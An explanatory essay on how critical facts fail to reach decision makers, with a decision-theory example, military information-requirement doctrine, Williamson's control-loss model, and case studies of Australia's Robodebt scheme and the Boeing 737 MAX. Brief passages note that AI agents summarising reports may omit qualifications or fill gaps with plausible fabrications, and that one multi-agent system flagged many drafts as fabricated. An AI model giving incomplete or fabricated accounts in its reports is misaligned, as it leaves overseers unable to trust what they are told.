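# How decision makers lose sight of critical facts when AI and automation scale, and how reporting can keep them visible

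## What decision makers need to know, and how reports lose it

In any organisation of more than a few people, decision makers seldom see first-hand what they are deciding about. A minister does not read claimants' files, and a hospital board does not watch its prediction software at work on the wards. They rely on reports: summaries, scores, averages and briefings that other people, and increasingly computer systems, prepare. Nobody has time to read everything, so this reliance is unavoidable, and it usually works well enough. It fails when somebody in the organisation has, or could easily have obtained, a fact that would have changed the decision, but the decision maker does not learn of it in time.

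Organisational researchers studied this problem for decades before anyone connected it with AI. Automation changes the problem because software now handles cases that once went through many people. AI agents (language models that carry out a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a database) have also begun to write some of the reports.

### Facts that would change a decision

A decision-critical fact is one that would change a decision if the decision maker knew it in time. The decision maker is whoever has authority to start, stop or change something, such as a minister, a board, a clinician or a regulator. Whether a fact qualifies depends on its effect on the decision, however grave or dull it is. The same fact can be critical for one decision maker but not for another. A test result matters much more to a manager who can still hold back a product than to a board that hears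 of it after the launch.

An invented example shows what such a fact is worth. A company must decide whether to release a system. It gains 10 if it releases a sound system, loses 100 if it releases a flawed one, and gains nothing if it withholds the system. Experience suggests that 5% of systems are flawed. Every flawed system fails the company's safety test. Some sound systems fail too, so one sixth of all systems fail.

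| Rule | Sound systems released, per 100 | Flawed systems released, per 100 | Average value per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 95 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Withhold whatever failed the test | 83.3 | 0 | 8.3 |
| Release exactly the sound ones (perfect knowledge) | 95 | 0 | 9.5 |

If a report omits the test result, the decision maker is left with the top row. The omission therefore lowers the average gain by about 3.8 per decision, nearly as much as the average gain from releasing without knowing the result.

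This is because the test result can move the chance of a flaw past the point where the company should stop releasing. Release is the better choice as long as that chance is below one in eleven, or about 9%. Before the test the chance is 5%. After a failed test it is 30%, and releasing such a system loses 23 on average. With a weaker test, which all flawed systems fail but so do many sound ones, for a total of 60% of all systems, a failure raises the chance of a flaw only to 8.3%. The right decision is still to release, so leaving the result out of the report does no harm. But if a system fails two independent tests of this kind, the chance of a flaw rises to nearly 14%, and the company should hold it back. Someone who judges each warning separately may therefore have good reason to leave both out, and the decision maker will then release a system that should have been held back.

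The example also suggests why such omissions last. Because 70% of the systems that fail the better test are sound, a manager who releases one without hearing of the failed test will usually gain 10, which a cautious colleague would have given up. The manager will then conclude from the good result that the report left nothing out.

### Critical information requirements

The US armed forces apply this idea through commander's critical information requirements, or CCIRs. Joint doctrine defines them as "elements of information the commander identifies as being critical to timely decision making" (quoted in Bolton and Prescott, 2024, *Commander's Critical Information Requirements*). The commander approves the list, which has one part on the adversary and the surroundings and another on the state of the commander's own forces.

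Bolton and Prescott recommend that a staff draw up the list by starting from the decisions the commander will probably face, then asking what the commander would have to know to make each one. The simplest form is a sentence with three parts: *if* this is true of the adversary or the environment, *and* this is true of our own forces, *then* the commander must make this decision. For the company above, the sentence might be "*If* the system fails its safety test, *and* the launch can still be postponed, *then* the head of product must decide whether to withhold the system." Anyone who comes across a failed test can see from that sentence who needs to know and why.

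*Commander's Critical Information Requirements (CCIRs)* (2020), an advisory paper from J7, the part of the Joint Staff responsible for training, tells headquarters to write the list during planning, not in the operations room once events are under way. It also asks each command to specify how soon someone must be told and what counts as telling them, including whether an email is enough or a telephone call is required, and whether it is enough to tell the commander's aide.

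CCIRs cover information for slow decisions as well as urgent ones, though people often take them for a list of things to report at once. Armchair General, a military magazine, comes close to this reading when it says the intent is for whoever sees such a fact to pass it to the commander unfiltered. That suits the urgent items, but many decisions at higher headquarters depend on slower assessments, such as whether a campaign is achieving its aims, and Joint Staff J7 counts the information behind those as critical too. A commander will also want to hear immediately that an aircraft has crashed, but the news may call for a press release or a report to higher headquarters and no decision. J7 lists such events under "wake-up" criteria and complains that staffs confuse them with CCIRs. Bolton and Prescott found the same confusion in exercises.

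Lists of questions also grow. According to Armchair General, General Frederick Franks tried to limit his intelligence questions to six, but the usual result is a huge list of questions about everything. People also don't always follow doctrine. The U.S. Army's *Staff Facilitation of Commander Decision Making in LSCO* (large-scale combat operations) describes repeated exercises in which staff work failed to supply the information commanders needed for their decisions.

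A harder limit is that operational commanders work in surroundings too complex for anyone to predict every decision, as Joint Staff J7 concedes. It expects much of the information behind their major decisions to come from conversation and broad assessment. A list set in advance covers only the failures somebody imagined, so it needs regular revision, and decision makers need another channel for the rest. The advice is based on what trainers and officers saw in headquarters and exercises, which is good evidence of how such lists go wrong but weaker evidence of how much a good one helps.

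### Conclusions that travel without their evidence

Knowing which facts matter is of little use if they are lost before they reach decision makers. In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon called the usual mechanism "uncertainty absorption", in which someone draws a conclusion from a body of evidence and passes it on without the evidence or the doubts behind it. The next person then treats the conclusion as a fact and reasons from it. March and Simon were describing ordinary work, and organisations could hardly do without it, because leaders who received every doubt would have to redo their staff's work.

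Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, gives the example of an analyst who writes that option A performs best if demand stays above a certain level and a certain supplier remains available, and that confidence is moderate. By the time the sentence reaches the executive who must approve the plan, it has become a statement that analysis identifies option A as optimal. The claim's epistemic status, meaning whether it is verified, reported, inferred or assumed, has changed from a conditional inference to a finding. Nobody lied, and each person who shortened the text may have done so sensibly.

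Hill calls this loss "qualification attrition" and distinguishes it from shortening, since a one-page brief can keep the two conditions and the word "moderate", while a two-hundred-page report can bury them. Whatever the report's length, the person with authority to approve needs to be able to see, understand and challenge the conditions. Hill offers a theory, without data on how often the loss occurs or how much harm it does, and notes that the mechanism is older than AI.

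For the cumulative effect of many such steps the classic treatment is Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*. Oliver Williamson, an economist, wanted to know why firms do not grow without limit, and his answer was control loss. Suppose each subordinate carries out a fraction α of what the superior intended. In a firm with n levels there are n − 1 handoffs, points at which one person passes work or information to another, and the control that remains is

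A = α^(n−1).

Williamson's α measures the share of intentions carried out at each handoff between levels. If α is 90%, the four handoffs in a five-level firm leave 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%, compared with 73% in a four-level firm. Reading the 66% as the share of facts that reach the top is an analogy, but Williamson did apply the same reasoning in both directions. Each added level puts the top executive further from the basic data and the workers further from the executive's instructions.

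van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, who reprint long passages of Williamson's argument, trace it to experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett. He had people retell a passage from one to the next along a chain. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings, and some opinions came out reversed. In a version with drawings, eighteen people each copied the previous person's sketch, and an owl ended as a recognisable cat. Bartlett also noticed that his subjects could be quite content with their work, believing that they had left out only inessential matters. That detail bears on reporting more than the owl does, because asking people whether they passed on everything important will not reveal the loss.

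Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn report two challenges to the model from other economists and reject both. Marris and Mueller argued in 1980 that errors add up linearly along the chain and that good monitoring can contain them. Calvo and Wellisz argued in 1978 that if employees cannot tell when someone is checking their work, the number of levels doesn't limit a firm's size. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn answer that a constant error rate applies only to what is still intact, so the losses compound, and that the result about checking depends on special assumptions. Even if they are right about the theory of the firm, unannounced checks are sensible for anyone who reads reports, because a check that goes straight to the bottom level bypasses every handoff.

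Bartlett's chains also differ from a modern office in that his subjects relied on memory. A figure in a written report can pass through twenty people unchanged, so the greater danger is that one of them decides it is not worth including. Williamson's fraction does not capture this, because it counts every part of the message equally. The 66% that survives may include everything the decision maker needs, or may lack the one result the decision depends on.

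Once that result has been left out, no later reader can recover it from the summary alone. Suppose one system passed its safety test and another failed, but the summary for each reads "review complete, ready for release". Because the summaries are identical, even the most careful reader can do no better than the general rate of 5%. This follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory: if each stage sees only the output of the stage before, no later stage can add information about the origin. A reader may suspect an omission, or know that a certain author leaves things out, but to find out which system the summary describes, the reader has to go back to the test record or to a person who has seen it. Provenance, the record of where a statement came from, is valuable because it lets a reader check the statement against its source without making the summary any longer.

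A language model that improves the prose of a thin summary can't recover the missing facts any more than another late reader can, and it may make matters worse by filling the gap with something plausible. *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) describes a system for writing documents designed with this problem in mind. One AI agent drafts, a second checks the draft against the sources, and a third, which can't see the sources, judges whether the argument is coherent. Over 474 writing tasks, the second agent classified 52% of the drafts it reviewed as fabricated. This figure comes from a working system without a controlled comparison, and the system itself drafted the paper under Waites's direction. It suggests that source checks raise many objections, but it doesn't measure how often those objections were right. Other researchers have measured more directly what AI agents lose when they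 report to one another.

### Five ways a fact is obscured

The failed safety test can miss the decision maker in five ways, and each leaves the fact in a different place.

1. Nobody records it. The team never ran the test, or ran it and had no field in which to enter the result. No search of the files will find it afterwards. Somebody has to run the test again, or ask the people who were in the room.

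2. Somebody records it and nobody reads it. The result sits in a log among thousands of others. Joint Staff J7 describes a relative of this problem in military operations rooms, where staff sometimes stopped tracking a significant event before anyone had finished the follow-up.

3. It disappears in aggregation or in a summary. Aggregation means replacing many separate values with one total, average or score. If a system passes nineteen tests out of twenty, a pass rate of 95% is correct, and the decision maker cannot tell from it that the one failure was the safety test.

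4. It stays below a reporting threshold, or someone withholds it. A reporting threshold is the level of seriousness below which nobody need escalate a matter, that is, pass it to someone with more authority. In one list that Joint Staff J7 reproduces, a command post that loses communications for more than two hours counts as a serious incident. Five losses of an hour and a half each would not trigger that rule, though a commander might well want to know of them, for the same reason that two feeble tests can justify a decision which neither justifies alone. Deliberate withholding differs in motive. The person at the top is equally ignorant in both cases.

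5. It arrives late or goes to the wrong person. Lateness has two components that are worth keeping apart. The detection lag is the time between an event and the moment the responsible organisation knows of it; the notification lag is the time from then until the organisation tells those who must act. Better monitoring shortens the detection lag and does nothing about a manager who knows and waits.

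A single fact can meet several of these obstacles in turn. Someone may find it in a log, and a colleague may then obscure it by averaging. It helps to know which obstacle came first because the remedies differ; more logging, for example, will not fix a threshold that is set too high.

All five look the same to the decision maker, because in each case nothing arrives. No news of a failed test might mean that the system passed, that news of the failure is stuck somewhere, or that nobody ran the test. One of the status charts in Joint Staff J7's paper solves part of this problem. Besides marks for a condition achieved, partly achieved or not achieved, it has one for "not assessed", which tells a commander that nobody has checked.

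### What automation changes

Adopting AI can also change how many cases each supervisor answers for. Banerjee and Singh (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, build a mathematical model of a firm that gives each task to a person or to an AI system, whichever costs less once risk is included. In the model, adopting AI leads to fewer levels of management, with more subordinates under each manager. This result follows from their assumptions about cost, not from observations of real firms. If it holds, reports would pass through fewer handoffs and, by Williamson's reasoning, should lose less information along the way. But Williamson also held that a manager who takes on more must give up some of the detail about each part. A supervisor with 400 minutes a day for checking can spend two minutes on each of 200 cases. If software raises the number to 20,000, the supervisor has just over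 one second for each.

Fewer people also see the raw case. A clerk who opens a file will sometimes notice something the form has no field for, such as a letter that contradicts the recorded income. When nobody opens the file, the organisation loses that chance unless it deliberately creates another way to catch such things. Banerjee and Singh note that AI systems may process large volumes of routine information better than people and still fail on new kinds of exception. Hill observes that when operations are automated, an executive may have exercised authority long before a case is decided, by approving the system's objectives, thresholds and permissions. The decision-critical facts then concern how the approved rules perform over thousands of cases, and no individual case file contains them.

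Using one template across many sites can also make an omission harder to notice. Suppose 200 sites each send in a safety report, and each report has a one in ten chance of leaving out the failed test. If local staff write the reports independently, about 20 will leave it out and 180 will include it, and anyone who compares them will notice the difference. If all the sites use one template, with the same one in ten chance that its designer forgot the field, then either every site reports the result or none does. The average number of omissions is the same, but if the designer forgot the field, there is no complete report to compare with the others. Hill warns of a similar problem in AI-written analysis, where several outputs seem to confirm one another because they share a premise.

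But software can also record and search what people never could. It can log the time of every step, keep the original beside the summary, and search a million files for a pattern that no single clerk would have seen twice. A correction can reach all 200 sites as easily as an omission does. One rule that blocks any release until someone has entered the test result and the head of product has seen it could recover most of that 3.8 per decision at every site at once. Checking can also be cheap, as Waites puts the average cost of a completed document at 29 cents, including several rounds of drafting and review. Williamson's argument depends on how little a human manager can take in, and software can take in much more.

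This argument is strong for facts that nobody would otherwise have recorded, but weaker for the other four ways of losing a fact. Someone still has to think of the question before a search can help, and choose what goes on the first page. A manager who would rather not escalate bad news can withhold it even when the log is perfect. Automation may well reduce the number of unrecorded facts while increasing the number that nobody reads.

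Much of the best evidence comes from systems that follow simple rules and involve no AI in today's sense. Australia's Robodebt scheme issued welfare debts based on averaged incomes, and the flight-control software of the Boeing 737 MAX followed fixed instructions. Official inquiries documented both cases in detail. Investigators obtained internal emails and memos and questioned people who had written or received them, so readers can trace a single fact from person to person and date each step. The comparison with newer systems is limited because a fixed rule gives the same output every time and an investigator can run it again, whereas a language model that summarises the same file twice may leave out a different condition each time.

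## Australia's Robodebt scheme: automated debts and missing legal advice

Robodebt is the popular name for an Australian government scheme that used tax records to decide, largely by computer, that people on welfare had been overpaid and had to repay money. It began with pilots in 2015 and went into full operation in September 2016. The government stopped raising debts on averaged income alone in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General advised that such figures could not prove a debt. Government lawyers had raised the same problem five years earlier.

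Catherine Holmes led the Royal Commission (a public inquiry with power to compel evidence) that examined the scheme and reported in July 2023. It heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 government documents. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview chapter, which covers the scheme from first proposal to collapse. The Department of Human Services ran the benefits system and designed the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy and legislation behind it.

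### How the scheme raised a debt

The process had four steps.

1. Human Services obtained from the tax office the annual earnings that a person's employers had reported.
2. A computer compared them with the income the person had declared while on benefit. If the two differed, the department sent a letter telling the person to explain the difference online.
3. If the person did not reply, could not explain the difference or simply confirmed the employer's figure, the system divided that figure evenly among the fortnights of the period the employer had given. This was often the whole financial year.
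4. Wherever the resulting fortnightly income was too high for the benefit the person had received, the system recorded an overpayment. The department then demanded the money, sometimes with a 10% penalty. It could deduct the debt from current benefits, take a tax refund or send debt collectors.

Human Services had compared tax and welfare records for years. The change lay in what it did after finding a mismatch.

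| | Earlier reviews | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | About 20,000 files a year, chosen for the largest and likeliest overpayments | 20,000 letters a week after the full launch |
| Who looked into the mismatch | A compliance officer, who read the file and contacted the person | In most cases nobody at the department; the person answered online |
| Evidence for the debt | Payment details from the person or the employer | The annual tax figure, unless the person disproved it |
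| Period covered | One year at a time | Several years, going back about five |

The plan was to review 866,857 mismatches from three financial years. The government expected its package of welfare measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from this plan. The Royal Commission thought officials had reasoned badly, because a mismatch does not necessarily mean an overpayment, and the 20,000 files already reviewed for each year had probably yielded most of the money there was to find.

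### What averaging hides

Suppose someone earns $1,500 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the next 13 on benefits, correctly declaring no income. The tax record shows $19,500 for the year, and averaging assigns $750 to every fortnight, including those without work. Under a simplified benefit rule, the first $150 of fortnightly income is free and each further dollar reduces the benefit by 50 cents, so an income of $750 would reduce it by $300. Over the 13 fortnights on benefits, the system calculates an overpayment of $3,900, though the person owes nothing.

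Suppose a second person earns $750 every fortnight of the year, goes on benefit for the last 13 fortnights and wrongly declares no income. This person does owe $3,900.

| | Worked half the year | Worked all year |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight, first half | $1,500 | $750 |
| Earnings per fortnight, second half | $0 | $750 |
| Annual earnings on the tax record | $19,500 | $19,500 |
| Income declared while on benefit | $0 | $0 |
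| Money actually owed | $0 | $3,900 |
| Debt under averaging | $3,900 | $3,900 |

The computer has the same two numbers for both people, $19,500 and zero, so no calculation on those numbers could tell the two apart. The difference is in the payslips and the employer's payroll. Under the old process, a compliance officer would ask for those details, but Robodebt left it to the person who received the letter to get them.

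Many people could not do it. The debts went back as long as five years, but the department's own website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed. Letters went to old addresses, and staff had deliberately omitted the compliance team's phone number from them to push people online. The system could not detect unusual cases. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Royal Commission's description of it as business rules that could not "move outside of specific and defined action".

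In Human Services' 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. At that rate, about 520,000 of the 866,857 mismatches would have gone unanswered, and averaging would have settled most of those. A minister who knew this would have understood that averaging would be the usual way to calculate a debt. But the department launched the online system without properly evaluating the pilots. By 27 January 2017, according to its own figures, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76% of those who had been through the online process.

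By then, newspapers were reporting many cases of people with demonstrably wrong debts. In December 2016 the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations, wrote to the Minister for Human Services explaining how averaging produced these errors. The minister's office now had this explanation in writing, and the government chose to defend the scheme.

### How the legal warning dropped out of the Cabinet proposal

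The Social Security Act 1991 already dealt with the problem in the example by basing a person's entitlement on what they actually earned in each fortnight. In late 2014 Human Services asked Social Services about its idea, and Social Services asked its in-house lawyers for an opinion. The lawyers were concerned that averaging might not be consistent with the Act. The policy staff were more direct. In a November 2014 email, reported in The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, the acting director David Mason called the proposal "flawed" because averaging "does not accord with legislation". Two officials at Human Services also had reservations because nobody had tested the idea with lawyers, policy staff or outside groups, but one of them felt time pressure to push it forward.

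According to LSJ, a legal magazine, the Royal Commission found no evidence that Social Services passed its legal advice to Human Services at the time. But on 16 January 2015 Human Services sent its minister, Marise Payne, a brief that mentioned a possible need for legislation, and Social Services repeated its concern in January and February. So Human Services knew the advice's conclusion but probably not the legal reasoning, which would have made the conclusion harder to dismiss.

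On 12 February officials also told the two ministers, Payne and Scott Morrison (Minister for Social Services), that on Social Services' advice the scheme would need a change in the law. They did so in an Executive Minute, a formal brief asking for a decision. Morrison signed it on 20 February, agreeing that the departments should develop the proposal and work on the necessary legislation.

Eleven days later, the warning was missing from the draft proposal for Cabinet, dated 3 March. Officials stated in the draft that the scheme required no legislation. They did not mention averaging or any legal risk, and they wrote, falsely, that the method of assessing income would stay the same. On 25 March the Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee approved the proposal, one of 51 from the social services portfolio for that budget, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford*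 (2026). A committee member would have had to already know about averaging to ask whether it was legal.

The Royal Commission did not think the proposal could really have changed in those eleven days so that it no longer needed legislation. The plan still covered 866,857 cases, and the estimated savings had fallen only from $1.2 billion to $1.1 billion. Savings on that scale depended on not having people check each case. The Royal Commission wrote that it was "not credible" that anyone closely involved believed the plan no longer used averaging. A lawful version would have required Parliament to retrospectively change the rules under which people had already received their benefits, and the Royal Commission expected that such a bill would have met strong opposition.

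### The Ombudsman's investigation

In early 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates government agencies, began an inquiry into the scheme, including whether it was legal. Mark Gladman, a lawyer at Human Services, was also examining its legality. On 10 January he told a colleague that the arguments for averaging were "weak" and urged the department to get urgent outside advice, according to InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023).

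Social Services obtained a new opinion from one of its own lawyers, who wrote that the government could rely on averaged income "as a last resort" if a person had not supplied anything better. The lawyer cited no statute or case. Even if the opinion was correct, it poorly matched how the scheme worked, since Human Services had used averaging against three quarters of the people in the online process.

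The department gave the Ombudsman this 2017 opinion but not the one from 2014. When his office pressed for earlier advice, senior officials handed over the 2014 opinion and said it no longer applied because Human Services had since changed the process to let people correct the tax figures. But the plan had allowed for those corrections from the start.

The Ombudsman decided not to raise the question of legal authority in his April 2017 report, but he concluded that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law. Human Services staff had contributed a good deal to the text. Ministers and officials then cited the report to journalists, opposition politicians and a Senate committee as proof that the scheme was lawful. People who relied on the report were therefore relying on officials' account of their own legal advice, published under the name of an independent watchdog.

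### The tribunal rulings

People who disputed a debt could ask the Administrative Appeals Tribunal to review it. From 2016 some members of its first tier ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a long-serving member, gave the first of five such decisions with detailed legal reasons, according to *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a Department of Social Services transcript of remarks by a minister whose government had set up the inquiry. The scheme continued for another two years and eight months after that decision.

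Human Services could have appealed to the tribunal's second tier for a more authoritative answer. The New Daily's *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (2023) reported that Carney told the inquiry the department usually "rapidly appealed" decisions that threatened a major policy, yet it never appealed a ruling that a robodebt was unlawful. It complied with each ruling for the person concerned and kept averaging everyone else's income. Its arrangements with Social Services required it to refer rulings that raised significant points of law, but it did not refer these until mid-2018. The tribunal held first-tier hearings in private and did not publish the decisions, so a person who won had no way of alerting the next person.

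The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that 114 other tribunal decisions accepted averaging. But the Royal Commission found that the members who made them had not considered the statutory provisions on which Carney relied. A manager who saw only a count of wins and losses would have missed this.

The manager of the department's appeals branch told the inquiry that 400 people could not read all 13,000 tribunal decisions made each year, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). That is about 33 decisions per person per year. Most of the 400 presumably had other work, but somebody had to read each case the department lost closely enough to carry out the tribunal's orders. The manager also said she had not read the 2014 legal advice.

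When Human Services did refer a tribunal ruling in 2018, Social Services asked a law firm, Clayton Utz, for an opinion. The firm's August draft stated that the department could not determine entitlements by averaging. Nobody finalised the draft or acted on it. In a 2021 judgment quoted in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review*, the Federal Court held that the government could have avoided the hardship by heeding the tribunal's rulings or appealing them.

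### Court cases and compensation

Two lawsuits ended the practice. During the first, government solicitors advised in March 2019 that averaging could not establish the applicant's debt. Human Services used other evidence to recalculate the debt as zero, hoping this would end the case, but at the solicitors' suggestion it also asked the Solicitor-General for an opinion. After receiving that opinion in September, the government settled the second case and accepted a court declaration that averaged income could not show that a debt existed.

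In 2020 the government promised to refund $746 million to about 381,000 people and to write off debts totalling $1.751 billion. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) reports that the government had hoped to save $1.7 billion but the scheme ended up costing it $565 million.

The government also settled a class action that year, agreeing to pay $112 million in compensation on top of the refunds. The claimants accepted that sum before the Royal Commission had shown what officials knew. They reopened the case because of the commission's evidence, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt*. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another $475 million, subject to court approval. The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* puts the total, including cancelled and refunded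 debts, at about $2.4 billion.

### What the process lost and what officials withheld

Much of this could have happened without dishonesty. Dividing a year's income by 26 hides when a person earned it, whatever the programmer's motives. Haste explains much of the failure to evaluate the pilots, and unpublished rulings are easy to overlook. But the Royal Commission described the treatment of those rulings as part of a cover-up. It also found that officials had misled the Cabinet committee in 2015 and the Ombudsman in 2017.

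The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) in a sealed chapter. The NACC decided in April 2024 to take no action. Its inspector then found that the NACC's head had mishandled a conflict of interest, and a deputy commissioner began an investigation in April 2025. She heard evidence from the six people and 33 other witnesses over 35 days.

In March 2026, the deputy commissioner of the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. She found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled officers of Social Services while they were preparing the 2015 proposal. If he did, some of the people who worked on the proposal may not have known everything that was wrong with it. She also found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally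 misled the Ombudsman, or tried to. She based this on Wilson's omission of the 2014 advice from the first response and on three statements in the second, including the claim that Social Services had dropped its view that the law needed changing. The deputy commissioner made these findings on the balance of probabilities. Key admissions were not admissible in a criminal trial, and she referred neither official to prosecutors.

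She found that the other four, including Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, who headed Human Services until 2017, had not engaged in corrupt conduct. Morrison had already rejected the Royal Commission's criticisms as "wrong, unsubstantiated and contradicted by clear documentary evidence" (The New Daily, 2023). The Commission had accepted his evidence that his department should have warned him about possible legal problems, but called other parts of his evidence untrue.

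One accusation against Campbell shows how hard it is to establish afterwards what officials did. Human Services had hired the consultants PricewaterhouseCoopers to help fix the scheme, and it paid for a critical report that it never received. According to the Royal Commission, Campbell had told the firm not to deliver it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission demanded the firm's records and received eight documents. None recorded such an instruction, so it is unclear from them whether nobody gave it or nobody wrote it down.

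The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) held its Robodebt hearings in private because the law allows public ones only in exceptional circumstances. Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* criticises this, noting that the equivalent body in New South Wales questioned politicians in public and courts were still able to convict them later.

### Recommendations and reforms

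The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of which correspond to specific points where the warnings stopped.

The Royal Commission recommended that Cabinet proposals state whether the plan needs new legislation to be lawful. Officials included such a statement in 2015 and it was false, so this requirement alone would not have helped. The more useful recommendations are that departments attach the legal advice itself to every version of the proposal they circulate, and state whether the Australian Government Solicitor agrees with the advice. A minister could then check the statement about legislation against the advice.

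The Royal Commission recommended that departments finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they had not. That rule would have required someone to finalise the Clayton Utz draft, or explain in writing why not, by November 2018, a year before averaging stopped. The Commission also recommended publishing significant first-tier rulings and bringing them to senior officials' attention. It proposed that departments be legally required to help the Ombudsman, and that the Ombudsman keep a log of his dealings with them.

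The Royal Commission asked the government to consider a single legal framework for automated decisions. Under it, people affected would have a clear route to review, departments would explain in plain language how each system worked, and outside experts could inspect the rules. An expert with access to the rules could have found Robodebt's averaging error by hand. The commission also suggested a body with power to audit such systems for fairness as well as technical faults.

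The government accepted 56 recommendations fully or in principle but undertook only to consider the automation law and the audit body, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. Progress since then has been uneven. In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission reported that the changes to the budget process and to dealings with the Ombudsman were in place, and that it expected them to prevent a repeat of the misconduct it had found. Parliament was also replacing the tribunal. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, a judge explained how the bill for the new tribunal responded to the Royal Commission's findings.

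The law on automated decisions has moved more slowly. In March 2026 the independent MP Kate Chaney was still calling for a law, and argued in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (Chaney, 2026) that AI was making it more urgent. A month later an opinion article in The New Daily (2026) described a new aged care system in which an assessor visits the person and enters their answers, and a program calculates the support package. An assessor who sees that the result is wrong cannot override it.

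## The Boeing 737 MAX: a known fault, the regulator and the board

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months of each other, killing everyone on board. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 with 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019 with 157. In both cases, a faulty sensor caused automatic software to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. As with Robodebt, people inside the organisation had written down the important facts years before. Officials in Canberra dropped a warning they knew was serious, whereas many of Boeing's engineers seem to have believed that what they knew was not serious enough to pass on.

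*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) is the fullest account. Committee staff obtained about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, airlines and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States. Democratic staff wrote the report, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Its judgements of Boeing's motives therefore deserve some caution, but many of its dates and quotations come from Boeing's own files.

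### What MCAS did

The MAX's engines were larger than the previous 737's and mounted in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in certain conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) became too steep, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail, to push the nose down. It did so without a command from the pilots, most of whom did not know MCAS existed.

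The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them, so it could not distinguish a nose that was too high from a broken sensor. If it had compared both readings, it could at least have detected a disagreement and switched itself off. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times.

The same aircraft had the same trouble on a flight the day before. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, told the crew to use two switches that cut power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain wrote several of the warnings in the maintenance log but didn't mention the switches, and the next crew took over without knowing how the previous crew had dealt with the problem.

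### Hazard ratings as reporting thresholds

Aircraft engineers grade each possible failure by its effect, as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. US certification standards allow a major failure at most about once in 100,000 flight hours and a catastrophic one about once in a billion, and no single fault may cause a catastrophe. The grade determines how much analysis engineers must do and how closely the FAA is likely to look, so in practice it works as a reporting threshold.

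According to a September 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, Boeing graded an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major" because its engineers assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it quickly. This is an example of uncertainty absorption. Anyone who later worked from the grade was relying on a forecast of how pilots would behave, and the word "major" would not have prompted them to question it.

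Boeing employees also did much of the FAA's checking. The FAA lets certain employees of a manufacturer, known as authorized representatives, approve parts of a design on its behalf, though the manufacturer pays them. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of the representatives who responded said they felt "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

### The slow response in the simulator

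In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a flight simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended MCAS activation and found the result "catastrophic". From July 2015 engineers included this finding in an internal document on MCAS requirements, next to a typical reaction time of about four seconds. They explained that after a slow reaction the pilot could not stop the aircraft from going too fast.

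One slow response does not show how often pilots are slow. But FAA guidance assumed a response within four seconds, and if that was only the typical time, some pilots would take longer. The test pilot presumably also knew about MCAS, which most airline pilots would not. An average would hide the slow responses. If nine pilots respond in 4 seconds and a tenth takes 11, the average is 4.7 seconds, but the tenth aircraft may still crash. If Boeing had treated a slow response as a realistic possibility, it would have struggled to grade the failure as less than catastrophic, and relying on one sensor would then have broken the rule about single faults.

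The result appeared on its own, rather than within an average, in at least six versions of the document between 2015 and 2018, and at least four authorized representatives knew of it. Boeing told the House committee that it had found no record of sharing those documents with the FAA, and explained that no rule required it to share them. One version became public in the record of a congressional hearing in October 2019, almost seven years after the test and a year after the first crash.

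### A larger role for MCAS

Boeing had a strong financial reason to keep MCAS inconspicuous. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving to the MAX from the previous 737. Southwest had 200 aircraft on firm order and options on 191 more, so the requirement would have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

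In June 2013 Boeing employees recorded a plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing function called Speed Trim, because emphasising that it was new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative agreed to the plan. The committee accepts that the description was technically accurate and that Boeing called MCAS new in some other material it gave the FAA.

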